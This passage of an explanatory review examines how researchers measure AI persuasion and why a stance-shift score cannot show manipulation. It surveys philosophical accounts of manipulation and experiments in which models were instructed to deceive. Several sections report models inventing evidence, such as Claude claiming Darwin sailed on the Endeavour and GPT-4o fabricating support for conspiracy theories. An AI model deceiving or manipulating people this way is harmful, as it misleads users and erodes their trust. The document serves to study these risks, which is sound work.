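*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested the value of facts more directly, by telling some models not to use them. Before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, AI models argued for one of the two leading candidates, and participants rated their preference between the candidates from 0 to 100. The experiments had no neutral control group, so the effects below are the gap in ratings between people who talked with one side's AI and people who talked with the other's. If both sides persuaded equally well, each moved people by about half the gap.

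| | United States, 2024 | Canada, 2025 | Poland, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 2,306 | 1,530 | 2,118 |
| Gap with facts (points) | 2.9 | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Gap without facts (points) | Not tested | 4.2 | 2.2 |
| Accuracy deficit of the right-wing candidate's AI (points out of 100) | 22.5 | 2.2 | 6.3 |

The effect may be smaller in America because voters already knew so much about Donald Trump and Kamala Harris. Another experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics fits that explanation. Among 193 people without extreme views on the measure, those who heard the case for it ended up 22.7 points more favourable to it than those who heard the case against.

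Telling the AI to avoid facts and evidence cut the gap by more than half in Canada and by more than three quarters in Poland. In Canada it also lowered the accuracy of the AI's statements by 4.7 points, so the AI that argued with facts was both more persuasive and more accurate there. The conflict between persuasiveness and accuracy in the levers experiments therefore seems to arise when a model uses a great many facts. But the instruction also led models to ask fewer thought-provoking questions and do less to answer objections in advance, which may explain some of the drop in persuasiveness.

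#### Why accuracy differed by political side

The AI arguing for the right-wing candidate was less accurate in all three countries. When Lin and colleagues had 12 other models write opening replies to American participants, the replies arguing for Trump were again less accurate. On the psychedelics measure, accuracy was about the same for both sides. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) suggests that persuasion by AI can exploit imbalances in what models "know", even when the models are told to be truthful.

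Part of the American gap may reflect how the checker scored the messages. Lin and colleagues used a search-connected model from Perplexity, and their published examples show that it sometimes marked passages down for being one-sided. It gave 0 out of 100 to a passage praising Harris's transparency, mainly for subjectivity and bias, and 0 to a passage on Trump's integrity, partly for bias and partly for misrepresenting the record. A persuader with an assigned position will always be one-sided, so a stricter test would score only whether each statement is true.

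The researchers tested the checker for political bias by showing 80 of its verdicts to 407 Democrats and 394 Republicans. On average, the group agreed with every verdict. But the participants were rating verdicts the checker had already reached, and it is easier to agree with a plausible verdict than to reach one independently.

The AI arguing for Trump was less accurate than the AI arguing for Harris, but it was not clearly more or less persuasive. The AI for Harris raised the share of people who said they would vote for her by 2.1 percentage points, and the AI for Trump raised his share by 1.4 points. The difference between the two effects could be due to chance.

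### Whether persuasion by information is benign

On an optimistic reading, people in these experiments were responding to evidence, as they should. In the levers experiments, facts moved people more than stories or appeals to their moral values did, even though many theories of politics hold that group identity makes people resist unwelcome facts. Vargiu and Nai conclude hopefully that civility and facts still matter, at least when a machine delivers them. David Rand, who worked on both the levers experiments and the election study, says in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that lies are not more compelling than truth. In his account, the errors are a by-product of having to supply a great many facts, because the model eventually runs out of good ones.

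On the pessimistic reading, people respond to the amount of apparent evidence, whether or not it is true. A long list of statistics looks like a strong case, and few people can check it during a chat.

| Finding | Reading it favours |
|---|---|
| Avoiding facts greatly weakened the AI in Canada and Poland | Evidence, though apparent evidence would also explain it |
| An additional false claim added almost nothing in the third levers experiment | Evidence |
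| The prompt to fabricate information did not raise the persuasive effect | Evidence, weakly, since accuracy hardly changed |
| Total claims predicted the effect better than accurate claims in the 2026 contest | Volume, weakly, with only 13 conditions |
| True and false claims were about equally associated with the effect in the 2026 contest | Volume |
| Persuadees did not notice inaccuracy | Volume, though careful people could also miss it |

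Even people who reason well will often be moved by false claims. Someone who hears that a policy cut waiting times by 30 percent, and cannot check it, may sensibly give the figure some weight. People who respond the same way to true and false claims are therefore not necessarily reasoning badly, but good reasoning gives them little protection against the false ones. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that accuracy will depend less on audiences than on those who build and deploy the models.

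Making every claim true would not settle the dispute, because a persuader can still present only the true considerations that favour its side. Argyle points out in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* that the democratic ideal of yielding to the better argument works only if people can consider reliable information about many positions. A persuader who gives twenty accurate facts in favour of a policy but leaves out the five best facts against it does not meet that standard. In defence of AI, Hackenburg and colleagues note that much political advocacy is already selective or misleading, so the fair comparison is with what people would otherwise have heard.

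#### An experiment that would separate the readings

The existing experiments cannot show which of the two readings is right, because the number of claims, their accuracy and their quality all changed together. Hackenburg and colleagues list several explanations that fit their contest data. Each claim may persuade people a little more. A longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person. Or people may treat the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong.

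In a better experiment, fact-checkers would first verify or disprove each claim in a pool, and independent judges would rate its relevance. Every persuadee would read messages of the same length at the same speed. Some would get five strong, relevant claims with explanations. Others would get the same five, stated briefly, plus 15 true claims with little bearing on the question. The extra claims should add almost nothing if people weigh evidence, but should move them further if volume impresses them.

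Varying only whether the claims were true would not separate the two readings, because under either one, people would believe false claims they cannot check. After the second rating, the researchers would need to give some persuadees time and a search engine, or tell them which claims were false, and then ask for a third rating. People who had relied on the false claims as evidence should move back towards their first rating, while those who had mainly been impressed by the length of the list should stay closer to their second.

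## Why the size of a shift cannot show whether it was manipulation

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of misleading someone with the truth, in which a person tries to keep someone else off a plane by telling them about real recent crashes. This looks like manipulation, but it is harder to say why. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers still disagree about how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence.

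### The main accounts of manipulation

Suppose a chatbot has to argue that a city should ban rental e-scooters. It tells the persuadee, accurately and in detail, about a child who died in a scooter accident, and the persuadee's rating rises by 20 points. Whether this was manipulation depends on which account of manipulation is right.

Manipulation is often said to bypass the target's reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) explains why this is hard to turn into a definition. Taken literally, it covers only influences that change behaviour without any deliberation, as subliminal advertising is popularly imagined to do. It would exclude guilt trips, because their targets still deliberate. A looser version counts any non-rational influence, but that includes graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up for a job interview. Treating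 some emotions as good reasons avoids this problem, but leaves open which emotional appeals are manipulative, the question the definition was meant to settle.

In 1996 the philosopher Robert Noggle defined manipulative action as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the norms that govern them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something that matters little to the choice. Philosophers who accept this approach disagree about whose norms count. Someone who passes on a false statistic in good faith has not manipulated anyone if the persuader's own norms count, but may have if the norms are objective.

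Noggle's original account does not easily cover nagging and peer pressure, which people often call manipulative even though they needn't produce a faulty belief or emotion. In 2025 Noggle extended the account by arguing that pressure works when people give in against their own better judgement, and that giving in this way is also a mistake. The extended account defines manipulation as influence that works by inducing either a faulty belief or emotion, or an action against one's better judgement.

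Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence. The manipulator intentionally and covertly influences someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in that person's decision-making. The influence is hidden if the person is not aware of it and could not easily become aware of it by trying to work out what was affecting them. Rational persuasion is open because it offers reasons that the person can evaluate. On this account, deception is a form of manipulation because planting a false belief is one way to influence someone covertly.

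Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, objects to the hidden-influence account because some manipulation is open. In one of Klenk's examples, an expert in targeted advertising sees more and more advertisements for baby products as she approaches 30. She knows why she is seeing them but still begins to doubt her decision not to have children. The account also implies that an attempt stops being manipulation if the target notices it, so the same act could be manipulation or not depending on how alert the target was.

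On Klenk's own definition, a manipulator aims to get someone to do, think or feel something by a particular method, and doesn't care whether that method reveals to that person any reasons they may have for it. Parents who trick a small child into eating vegetables may care very much that the child has good reasons to eat them, but they still count as manipulating the child if they don't care whether the trick reveals those reasons. Klenk suspects that this is often permissible. Klenk first called this attitude carelessness, but in *Rethinking Manipulation* prefers "indifference", because "careless" suggested someone lazy rather than a clever schemer.

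Carroll and colleagues are concerned with AI systems that learn to manipulate without their designers intending it. They describe four marks that a definition might use:

- **Incentive:** influencing the person would increase the system's reward during training.
- **Intent:** the system behaves as though it were planning how its influence will serve some objective.
- **Covertness:** the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
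- **Harm:** the person ends up worse off than they would have been without the influence.

Incentive, intent, covertness and harm are each difficult to use as marks of manipulation. A system could manipulate someone by chance, with no incentive to do so. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure intent in a machine, but a definition without it would count accidents as manipulation. Asking people whether an influence was hidden may prompt them to say yes. Deciding which changes of belief are harmful is politically contentious.

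Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. They class influence that a person knows about as persuasion if the person assents to it and as coercion if not. Klenk's advertising expert fits neither category well, because she never agreed to the influence but nobody has taken away any of her options.

| Account | The scooter story is manipulative if |
|---|---|
| Bypassing reason | Horror at the death took the place of thinking about the ban |
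| Faulty mental state (Noggle) | The chatbot used it to make a rare danger seem common |
| Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | The chatbot had inferred that the persuadee was an anxious parent and exploited this in a way they could not easily notice |
| Carelessness about reasons (Klenk) | The chatbot chose it because such stories raise ratings, whether or not it revealed a reason |
| Four marks (Carroll and colleagues) | Training rewarded such shifts, the chatbot planned the effect, and the persuadee was unaware of it and ended up worse off |

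None of these conditions mentions the 20 points.

### The argument in four steps

1. The score for a conversation depends only on the two ratings and the assigned direction.
2. Whether the conversation was manipulative depends on how the change came about, or on how the result compares with the person's informed judgement, meaning the view they would hold after hearing balanced, accurate information and having time to weigh it.
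3. Two conversations can have the same ratings and direction but differ in how the change came about, or in how the result compares with informed judgement.
4. So the score cannot settle whether a conversation was manipulative.

Step 1 follows from the formula for the signed shift. Subtracting the control group's average makes no difference, because researchers subtract the same number from both conversations.

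Someone could reject step 2 by defining manipulation much more broadly. Carroll and colleagues mention proposals to treat all intentional influence as manipulative, whether or not it does harm. Under that definition, any shift a persuader deliberately caused would be manipulation, and a well-controlled score would detect it. But a tutoring program would also be manipulating a pupil when it chose the next exercise to improve the pupil's understanding. Carroll and colleagues add that a person can meaningfully consent to influence, for example by asking a system to help them learn more mathematics.

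Klenk's account supports step 3. The reward model in the 2025 levers experiments chose replies only for their predicted effect, whether or not they revealed good reasons. That seems to meet Klenk's definition of manipulation, at least if a machine or its operators can have the relevant aim. Another persuader might choose the same replies because they give the best reasons. That persuader would produce the same shift without manipulating anyone, so on Klenk's account even a full transcript may not be enough to tell the two apart.

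If manipulative conversations usually produced larger shifts than other conversations, a large shift would still be evidence of manipulation, though not proof.

### Three conversations that end at 88 percent

A calculation shows how far apart two conversations with the same score can be. Take a factual claim, that a scooter ban would reduce serious injuries. The persuadee starts out 50 percent sure, which is odds of 1 to 1. Each point in favour multiplies the odds by 1.5, and each point against divides them by 1.5:

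odds after = odds before × 1.5^(points for − points against)

Five points in favour and none against multiply the odds by 1.5⁵, or about 7.6. Odds of 7.6 to 1 are a probability of 7.6/8.6, or 88 percent. The persuadee could reach that figure in three ways:

| What the persuadee hears | What there is to know | Belief afterwards | Belief after a full hearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five true points for | Five points for, five against | 88% | 50% |
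| Five invented points for | No points for, five against | 88% | 12% |
| Seven true points for, two against | The same nine points | 88% | 88% |

If the persuadee's rating is this probability on a 0 to 100 scale, the stance shift is +38 in all three conversations. In the first, the whole shift comes from what the persuader left out. In the second, it comes from lies, and an honest account would have moved the persuadee 38 points the other way. In the third, the persuadee has heard everything and reached their informed judgement.

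Each time, the persuadee updates correctly on what they hear. The formula assumes that they believe the persuader and that the points are independent. In practice, points often overlap, and someone who counts two statistics from the same survey as separate evidence will move too far even if both are true.

Inventing evidence is deception and the full hearing is rational persuasion, but the conversation with five true points is harder to classify. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, describes a similar case in which the persuader believes the claim and gives only sound reasons for it, but deliberately withholds a fact that the listener might take as evidence against it. Breakey calls this "rational manipulation" if the listener has no compelling reason to expect it. Breakey argues that it is wrong because people want to judge on all the evidence they would find relevant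 and have not agreed to let someone else filter it.

Leaving out a weak counterargument because time is short does not count, though that excuse is weaker in a long conversation. A chatbot with an assigned position may not believe its claim, which would put its argument outside Breakey's definition. This doesn't excuse the chatbot, since Breakey says such arguments may still be wrong for the same reasons.

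#### When the listener knows about the selection

A persuadee who knows the persuader is showing only one side should move less, and how much less depends on how the persuader chose the points. Suppose there are ten relevant points. Each has a 60 percent chance of favouring the claim if the claim is true and a 40 percent chance if it is false, so a favourable point, ignoring how it was selected, multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 1.5. The persuadee hears five points in favour.

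If the persuadee knows that the persuader always presents every supporting point and no others, they can work out that the other five points must be against the position. The two sets cancel out, so the persuadee should stay at 50 percent.

If they know only that the persuader presents five supporting points whenever at least five exist, they learn less about the remaining points. At least five exist 83 percent of the time if the claim is true and 37 percent of the time if it is false. Hearing five should multiply the odds that the claim is true by about 2.3, which raises its probability from 50 to 69 percent.

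With a hundred relevant points instead of ten, at least five would almost always support the claim, whether or not the claim is true, so hearing five should again leave the persuadee at 50 percent. Language models may be close to this case, since they can produce long lists of claims for either side of most policies. A persuadee can still learn from how good the points are, but can infer little about which side is right from how many there are.

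The charge of manipulation is also weaker when listeners know that the persuader is selecting what to tell them. People expect politicians and salespeople to present one side, and courts tell jurors that the rules exclude some kinds of evidence. Breakey argues that listeners who know this can decide whether to engage and can look elsewhere for what was left out. Two people might hear the same five arguments and shift by the same 38 points, but the one who took the persuader for a neutral adviser would have the stronger complaint.

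Experiments differ in how openly the persuader pursues its goal. In the contest between AI and expert humans, persuadees could probably see that their partner was arguing for one side. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, who work mainly at Google DeepMind, gave their model a covert goal in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026). A 10-point shift would give the same score in both studies, but the second would look worse on a hidden-influence account of manipulation.

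### What ground truth would mean for a "should" claim

People's views on banning scooters, like their views on regulating AI companions, depend on both the facts and how they weigh different values. Suppose researchers establish that a ban would prevent 40 serious injuries a year and cost riders and businesses £2 million a year, or £50,000 per injury prevented. Someone who thinks preventing an injury is worth £100,000 will support the ban, and someone who thinks it is worth £30,000 will oppose it, without either being wrong about the facts.

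A researcher would need an agreed answer for the weights as well as the facts to mark their final ratings right or wrong. Fact-checkers can at least try to establish the number of injuries, but there is no agreed answer for how much preventing an injury is worth. Moral questions may still have right answers, as many philosophers think, but researchers can't use those answers to score an experiment while informed people disagree about what they are.

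A persuader can change either what a person believes about the facts or the weights they give to outcomes. If the persuader falsely tells the person who would pay £30,000 to prevent an injury that a ban would prevent 80 injuries, the benefit appears to be £2.4 million and the person switches to supporting the ban. A fact-checker could catch that false claim. The persuader could instead describe one injured child's recovery so vividly that the person comes to value preventing an injury at £60,000. The benefit is again £2.4 million and the person makes the same switch, but every statement was true.

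The vivid description may have helped the person understand what a serious injury is like, so that £60,000 is closer to what they would say on reflection. Or it may have upset them so much that they gave a figure they would reject the next day. The forum post *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* argues more generally that people's goals are partly unsettled and open to influence, so it is hard to find a principled line between changing them through counsel and through manipulation.

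Another approach is to compare the person's new view with the one they would have held without the AI. Carroll and colleagues point out that this still requires a value judgement. If people would have drifted to the left or the right without the AI, treating that drift as the harmless baseline is itself a political choice. They also discuss asking people in advance what influence they want, and asking afterwards whether they approve of how they changed. But a persuader that has changed how much weight someone gives to different considerations may also have changed what they approve of. Comparing the person with people who have heard both sides, as in deliberative polls, helps more with missing facts than with these weights, because well-informed people still weigh considerations differently.

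### Very large shifts

People rarely give up a considered opinion in ten minutes, so when a persuader moves someone 40 points in that time, something other than good reasons may have moved them. In experiments by Costello and colleagues on promoting conspiracy theories, for example, one participant was 49 percent sure that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. GPT-4o argued for the theory with invented evidence, and the participant's confidence rose to 99 percent.

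The model then corrected its false claims in a second conversation, and the participant's confidence fell to 10 percent. The correction shifted confidence by 89 points, while the invented evidence had shifted it by 50.

The overall results of the first experiment also count against the suspicion. It had 1,092 participants and used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed. A fact-checking model rated about 90 percent of the theories discussed as false. Shifts of 40 points or more occurred in 16 percent of conversations where the model argued against the theory and 7 percent of those where it argued in favour. If the two kinds of conversation were equally common, about 70 percent of these shifts would have been towards disbelief, which was usually the accurate position.

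Part of the difference arises because participants began at 55 on average, so more of them could fall by 40 points than rise by 40. If their first ratings were roughly normally distributed, about 90 percent could have fallen that far and 67 percent could have risen that far. Among people who could move far enough, about 18 percent would then have fallen by 40 points and 10 percent risen by 40, which is a smaller gap in the same direction. The arguments against the theories were not wholly honest either, since 12 percent of their checkable claims were clearly false, compared with 27 percent of those in favour.

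A large shift may mean only that the person had never heard the case before. Someone who hasn't thought much about scooters may reasonably move a long way on hearing the best five points, which a person who has thought about them for years will already have taken into account. Manipulation can also produce small shifts, which a size threshold would miss. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) found, in 1,035 conversations between people and AI, that the manipulative tactics detected by existing methods did not correlate with how far beliefs moved.

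### Moving people equally well in both directions

A more promising test is whether the persuader does better when it has the truth on its side. In *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons*, the blogger Scott Alexander calls logical debate an "asymmetric weapon" because, in ideal conditions, it is stronger in the hands of people who are right. Violence works equally well for either side, and Alexander assumes that well-made documentaries do too. If a model can move people as far towards falsehood as towards truth, its influence seems to be symmetric.

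Researchers randomly assign the same persuader to argue for or against claims with known answers. If it is equally likely to convince people when it is right and when it is wrong, then convincing someone is no evidence that it was right. Costello and colleagues did this in three experiments with versions of GPT-4o. The table gives the average change in belief, with the share of clearly false claims in brackets.

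| Version of GPT-4o | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 points (27%) | −12.1 points (12%) |
| Standard | +11.9 points (23%) | −12.9 points (5%) |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 points (6%) | −11.0 points (4%) |

The first two versions did not move people significantly further in one direction than the other. The instruction to be accurate cut the effect of arguing for the theories by about two thirds but barely changed the effect of arguing against them. The test can therefore detect an important change in how a model persuades.

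Participants' own impressions would not have revealed the problem. In the first experiment, they rated the arguments for the theories 4.1 out of 5 for strength and the arguments against them 3.8, and they considered the two AIs about equally unbiased.

However, the test assesses the persuader, not any particular conversation. GPT-4o could have argued just as effectively that aircraft spray mind-altering chemicals, but that does not make its explanation of ordinary vapour trails manipulative. Similarly, a skilled barrister who could have won the case for either side may still have presented sound evidence for their own.

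The test also fails when the question has no known answer. In the calculation with five true points on each side, presenting only the supporting points raises belief from 50 to 88 percent, and presenting only the opposing points lowers it to 12 percent. The shifts are equal because the evidence is balanced, not because any point is false. Equal shifts on a policy question may also mean that the evidence is balanced.

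Unequal shifts are also hard to interpret. The side with the larger shift may have better reasons, but the audience may also have started further from it, or the model may have learned more material for it. Averaging the two directions together hides the difference between them, so it would be better to report them separately.

### If only outcomes matter

Some people may not care how a persuader changes minds if the result is good. If an invented story persuades someone to get a vaccination that protects them, they are better off than if an honest explanation had failed. On this view, the different ways of reaching 88 percent matter only if their consequences differ.

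Few philosophers hold that manipulation is wrong only when it harms its target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that showing a nudge benefits people does not settle whether it wrongly manipulates them. There can be a moral reason against manipulating someone even when the benefits outweigh it, as when an interrogator manipulates a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. On Massimo Renzo's account, it is manipulation to get people to do what they have good reason to do, but for the wrong reason.

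How a shift was produced also matters in practice. After the correction in the first experiment by Costello and colleagues, average belief in the conspiracy theories fell 5.8 points below its starting level. Those beliefs were mostly false, so the drop was welcome. But a true belief that rests on invented evidence may be just as fragile, and someone who learns that the vaccination story was false may trust the next honest explanation less.

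Even if manipulation is judged only by its outcome, the score can't show whether it occurred. In the calculation, a shift of +38 brings one persuadee to their informed judgement and leaves another 76 points from theirs. The same problem arises in law. Akbulut and colleagues explain that the European Union's AI Act prohibits certain subliminal and exploitative techniques only when they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. A regulator would therefore need evidence about both the technique and the harm, and a shift in ratings would not establish either.

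### Measuring capability and nothing else

Researchers who use the score can reply that they meant it to measure how far a model can move people, not to identify manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" rather than "manipulative efficacy" because legitimate persuasion, as well as manipulation, may have changed people's beliefs and behaviour. They count manipulative cues separately.

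A company has good reason to measure the total shift if it wants to know how much influence its model could give a fraudster or propagandist, because such people will use whatever works, including honest arguments.

The defence doesn't cover conclusions that go beyond capability. A safety test that treats a higher score as more manipulation will raise a false alarm when a new model scores higher because it explains policies more clearly, and will miss the change when a model replaces explanation with deceit but scores the same. A developer who trains a model to maximise the score rewards explanation and deceit equally, whatever the score was meant to measure.

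Stance shift can provide some evidence about manipulation when researchers control the method of persuasion and compare the results. In the experiments by Costello and colleagues, letting the standard model lie seems to have added about 7 points to its effect when it argued for conspiracy theories, but only about 2 when it argued against them. These are rough estimates, because the researchers recruited participants for the two experiments separately. Even when instructed to be accurate, the model could still present only one side, so the 7 points do not include any effect of selective argument.

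## What a known right answer adds

When a question has a known right answer, researchers can check whether persuadees ended up closer to the truth as well as how far they moved. They need to know how often people answer correctly on their own, and how often they do so when a persuader argues for the right answer or for the wrong one. A single persuasion score then splits into two:

gain = accuracy with a persuader arguing for the right answer − accuracy alone

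loss = accuracy alone − accuracy with a persuader arguing for the wrong answer

An ordinary stance-shift score counts movement toward the assigned position as success, whether that position is right or wrong. With a known right answer, we can separate the gain in accuracy when the persuader argues for the right answer from the loss when it argues for a wrong one. If it argues for each side equally often, its influence is (gain + loss) / 2, while the average change in accuracy is (gain − loss) / 2. A persuader with a gain and a loss of 10 points each has an influence of 10 points and leaves people no more accurate than before. Another with a gain of 18 points and a loss of 2 has the same influence but raises accuracy by 8 points.

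### A quiz with money at stake

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 1,242 Americans, of whom 354 acted as persuaders and 888 took a ten-question quiz. Of the quiz takers, 180 worked alone, 354 chatted with a human persuader and 354 chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to steer the quiz taker toward the right answer ("truthful" persuasion) or the wrong one ("deceptive" persuasion). Quiz takers knew only that their partner might be a person or an AI, and might or might not be helpful.

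Some questions tested general knowledge, and some paired the right answer with an invented one. For example, one question asked whether the Incas or the fictional "Shiamesh" lacked a written language. Others asked for a forecast about two weeks ahead.

Claude's instructions allowed it to lie. In one chat, it had to persuade someone that Darwin's ship was not the Beagle. It said Darwin had sailed on the Endeavour and that it remembered studying this in a history of science class. A human persuader with the same task said the ship was the Terrier, named after the builder's favourite breed of dog.

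| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Human persuaders |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance, truthful | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| Compliance, deceptive | 45.7% | 35.4% |
| Accuracy, truthful | 82.4% | 78.0% |
| Accuracy, deceptive | 55.1% | 62.4% |

Compliance is the share of answers that matched the persuader's assigned answer. Claude achieved higher compliance than the human persuaders for both right and wrong assigned answers, and its lead was larger when it was deceiving people.

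Quiz takers who worked alone chose the right answer 70.2 percent of the time. Someone who ignored the persuader completely would therefore count as complying with a truthful one on about 70 percent of questions and with a deceptive one on about 30 percent. Higher compliance with truthful persuaders doesn't by itself show that truth is far more persuasive than falsehood.

Comparing accuracy with the solo group removes this problem. Claude's gain was 12.2 points and its loss was 15.1, so its influence was about 13.7 points and average accuracy fell by about 1.5. Human persuaders' gain and loss were both 7.8 points, so they influenced people without changing average accuracy.

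Claude's larger loss does not show that it was better at deceiving people than at informing them. Because 70 percent of answers were right to begin with, accuracy could rise by only 30 points but could fall by 70. Claude produced 41 percent of the possible gain and 22 percent of the possible loss. When Liu and colleagues excluded 12 questions that more than 90 percent of the solo group had answered correctly, the gain rose to 15.3 points and the loss fell to 10.9. The choice of questions can therefore determine whether the gain or the loss is larger. Liu and colleagues recommend that future studies use questions that about half of people answer correctly on their own.

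#### Earnings

Everyone received £5 for taking part. The 50 most accurate of the 708 quiz takers with a persuader received another £10, as did the 50 most successful human persuaders. Liu and colleagues conclude that deception reduced quiz takers' expected earnings, but its effect on accuracy is better evidence of harm. A wrong answer does lower the expected earnings of any individual whose rivals' scores stay the same, because it makes a bonus less likely. But the number of bonuses was fixed, so persuasion could change only who won them, not the total that quiz takers earned. Average earnings can't be compared with the solo group's either, because its 180 members competed for 25 bonuses of their own, an average of £1.39 per person compared with £0.71 for quiz takers with a persuader.

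#### The decline over ten questions

Claude's compliance rate began about 13 points above the human persuaders' and fell by about one point with each question, which would leave a lead of about 4 points by the tenth question. The human persuaders' rate did not change. Most of Claude's decline came when it argued for wrong answers, where compliance fell by 1.6 points per question. When it argued for right answers, the decline was small enough to be due to chance.

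Some quiz takers seem to have noticed that Claude was arguing for a wrong answer, and to have complied less afterward. Average compliance was 60.5 percent after a quiz taker had remained at least 80 percent confident in a right answer that Claude argued against, compared with 72.6 percent otherwise. Knowledge alone is unlikely to explain the drop. If people who notice errors complied less only because they know more and are harder to persuade throughout, a similar drop should appear with human persuaders, but the equivalent figures for them were almost identical, at 59.1 and 60.0 percent.

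Claude's style may have helped it at first and hurt it later, because a confident speaker seems knowledgeable until the listener notices a confident mistake. Claude wrote about 70 words per question, compared with 14 for the human persuaders, and used more words that express complete certainty, such as "absolutely" and "totally". These words were associated with higher compliance, although other features of Claude's writing may explain the association.

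#### The follow-up with DeepSeek

A second experiment, with 559 participants, used DeepSeek v3 and replaced the forecasts with questions about personal finance and conspiracy theories. People who worked alone were right 75.3 percent of the time. DeepSeek raised this by 8.3 points, to 83.6 percent, when it was truthful and lowered it by 17.5 points, to 57.8 percent, when it was deceptive.

Liu and colleagues recruited no new human persuaders, so they compared DeepSeek with those from the first experiment on the question types that both had used. DeepSeek was more persuasive than humans when it was deceptive (34.7 percent compliance against 28.2 percent), but they detected no such advantage when it was truthful. This comparison is weaker than the first, because the researchers did not randomly assign people between the two experiments.

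Both models are old. The version of Claude dates from October 2024, and Liu and colleagues ran the first experiment in February 2025. The human persuaders were ordinary participants hoping for a bonus. The results are good evidence that a model can mislead people more effectively than such participants can, but they are a poor guide to how large the difference would be with current models or expert persuaders.

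### When people cannot tell who is right

The quiz takers could sometimes catch a deceptive persuader because they knew many of the answers. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used questions on physics, probability, logic and facts that people found much harder. In its first experiment, 123 students answered 30 such questions with an average accuracy of 49 percent, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5. In the fifth conversation, the model always argued against the student's first answer, which was right for about half the students.

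The model persuaded the student in 79 percent of these final conversations. Students' average confidence in their answers rose from 21 to 76 percent, but their accuracy fell from 51 to 47 percent. A researcher who measured only the shift would have concluded that the model was very persuasive, and one who asked students how sure they felt would have thought the students had learned a lot.

Jones and colleagues found no general advantage to arguing for the right answer. The model succeeded in 82 percent of final conversations when it argued for a wrong answer and 76 percent when it argued for a right one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Across their experiments, arguing for the right answer helped only when people were already very confident in their own answer.

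Students learned from experience if the researchers told them the right answer after each conversation. A model that had been right in the first four conversations persuaded them 95 percent of the time in the fifth, and one that had been wrong in all four persuaded them 61 percent of the time. Without this feedback, people went along with a consistently wrong model 48 percent of the time and a consistently right one 38 percent of the time. Liu and colleagues revealed no answers until the end of their quiz, but their questions were easy enough for some people to tell for themselves whether the model was right. For harder questions, having a right answer helps the researcher much more than it helps the person being persuaded.

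### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

The four experiments by Costello and colleagues on promoting conspiracy theories tested something closer to ordinary beliefs. The 3,996 participants each named a theory they were unsure about, and the researchers admitted only those who rated its truth between 25 and 75 out of 100. Unlike the quiz, this left similar room for belief to rise or fall. The researchers then randomly assigned the model to argue for or against the theory. Nearly all the theories were false, so a fall in belief usually made it more accurate.

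In the first two experiments, GPT-4o raised belief about as much as it lowered it. The fourth experiment tested newer models on 1,272 participants. Its instructions again allowed the models to invent evidence.

| Model | Rise when arguing for the theory | Fall when arguing against it | Share of claims for the theory that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 points | 17.1 points | 41% |
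| Grok 4 | 20.9 points | 18.5 points | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 points | 25.3 points | 89% |

Claude and Grok raised belief in the theories slightly more than they lowered it, while Gemini lowered it more than it raised it, so truth had no consistent advantage across these models. A larger share of false claims did not go with more persuasion either, since Gemini had the largest share and raised belief the least. But three models are too few to establish a pattern.

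Given the same instruction to promote the theory, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 argued against it in 62.5 percent of conversations and refused in another 15.6 percent. Belief in the theory fell by 14.0 points. Its stance shift toward the assigned position was therefore −14.0, which would make it a very poor persuader, but it was the only one of the four models that made people's beliefs more accurate when told to mislead them. Stance shift alone does not show whether a model is unable to persuade or will not argue for something false.

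In the third experiment, instructing GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut the effect of promoting the theories by about two thirds, partly in the same way. In 14.8 percent of the conversations with this instruction, GPT-4o did not really argue for the theory, and belief fell by an average of 14.4 points. These conversations account for roughly 3 of the 7 points of the reduction. In the rest, GPT-4o argued for the theory but was less convincing. The third experiment was not preregistered, and its comparison group was recruited separately.

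Accurate claims could still mislead. Costello and colleagues looked at the quarter of conversations in each experiment where the claims supporting the theory were most accurate. Belief in the theory still rose by 10.7 and 11.5 points in the first two experiments, and by 5.1 points in the third. They call this paltering, the use of true statements to create a false impression. A fact-checker who marks each statement separately would miss much of it, but checking the final belief against the known right answer catches it.

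#### The later correction

After hearing a case for a theory, participants received a correction. In both experiments, the correction brought average belief below its original level, by 3.2 points in the second. The conditions were close to ideal for a correction. Participants first read that the AI might have used false information and confirmed that they understood this. A fresh copy of GPT-4o, with access to the entire earlier conversation and the persuader's instructions, then rebutted the false claims one by one. Someone misled outside a laboratory would rarely get a correction so quickly, or from a source that could tell exactly which claims to address.

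In the fourth experiment, people who had heard the case against a conspiracy theory also received a correction of any false claims in that case, and their belief in the theory stayed lower. This is some evidence against the idea that participants just follow whoever spoke last. The test is limited because a corrector that rebuts a few errors in a sound case has no reason to argue that the conspiracy is real. The researchers did not ask participants again weeks later, so it is unclear how long the effects of the corrections last.

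### Which parts of a conversation change beliefs

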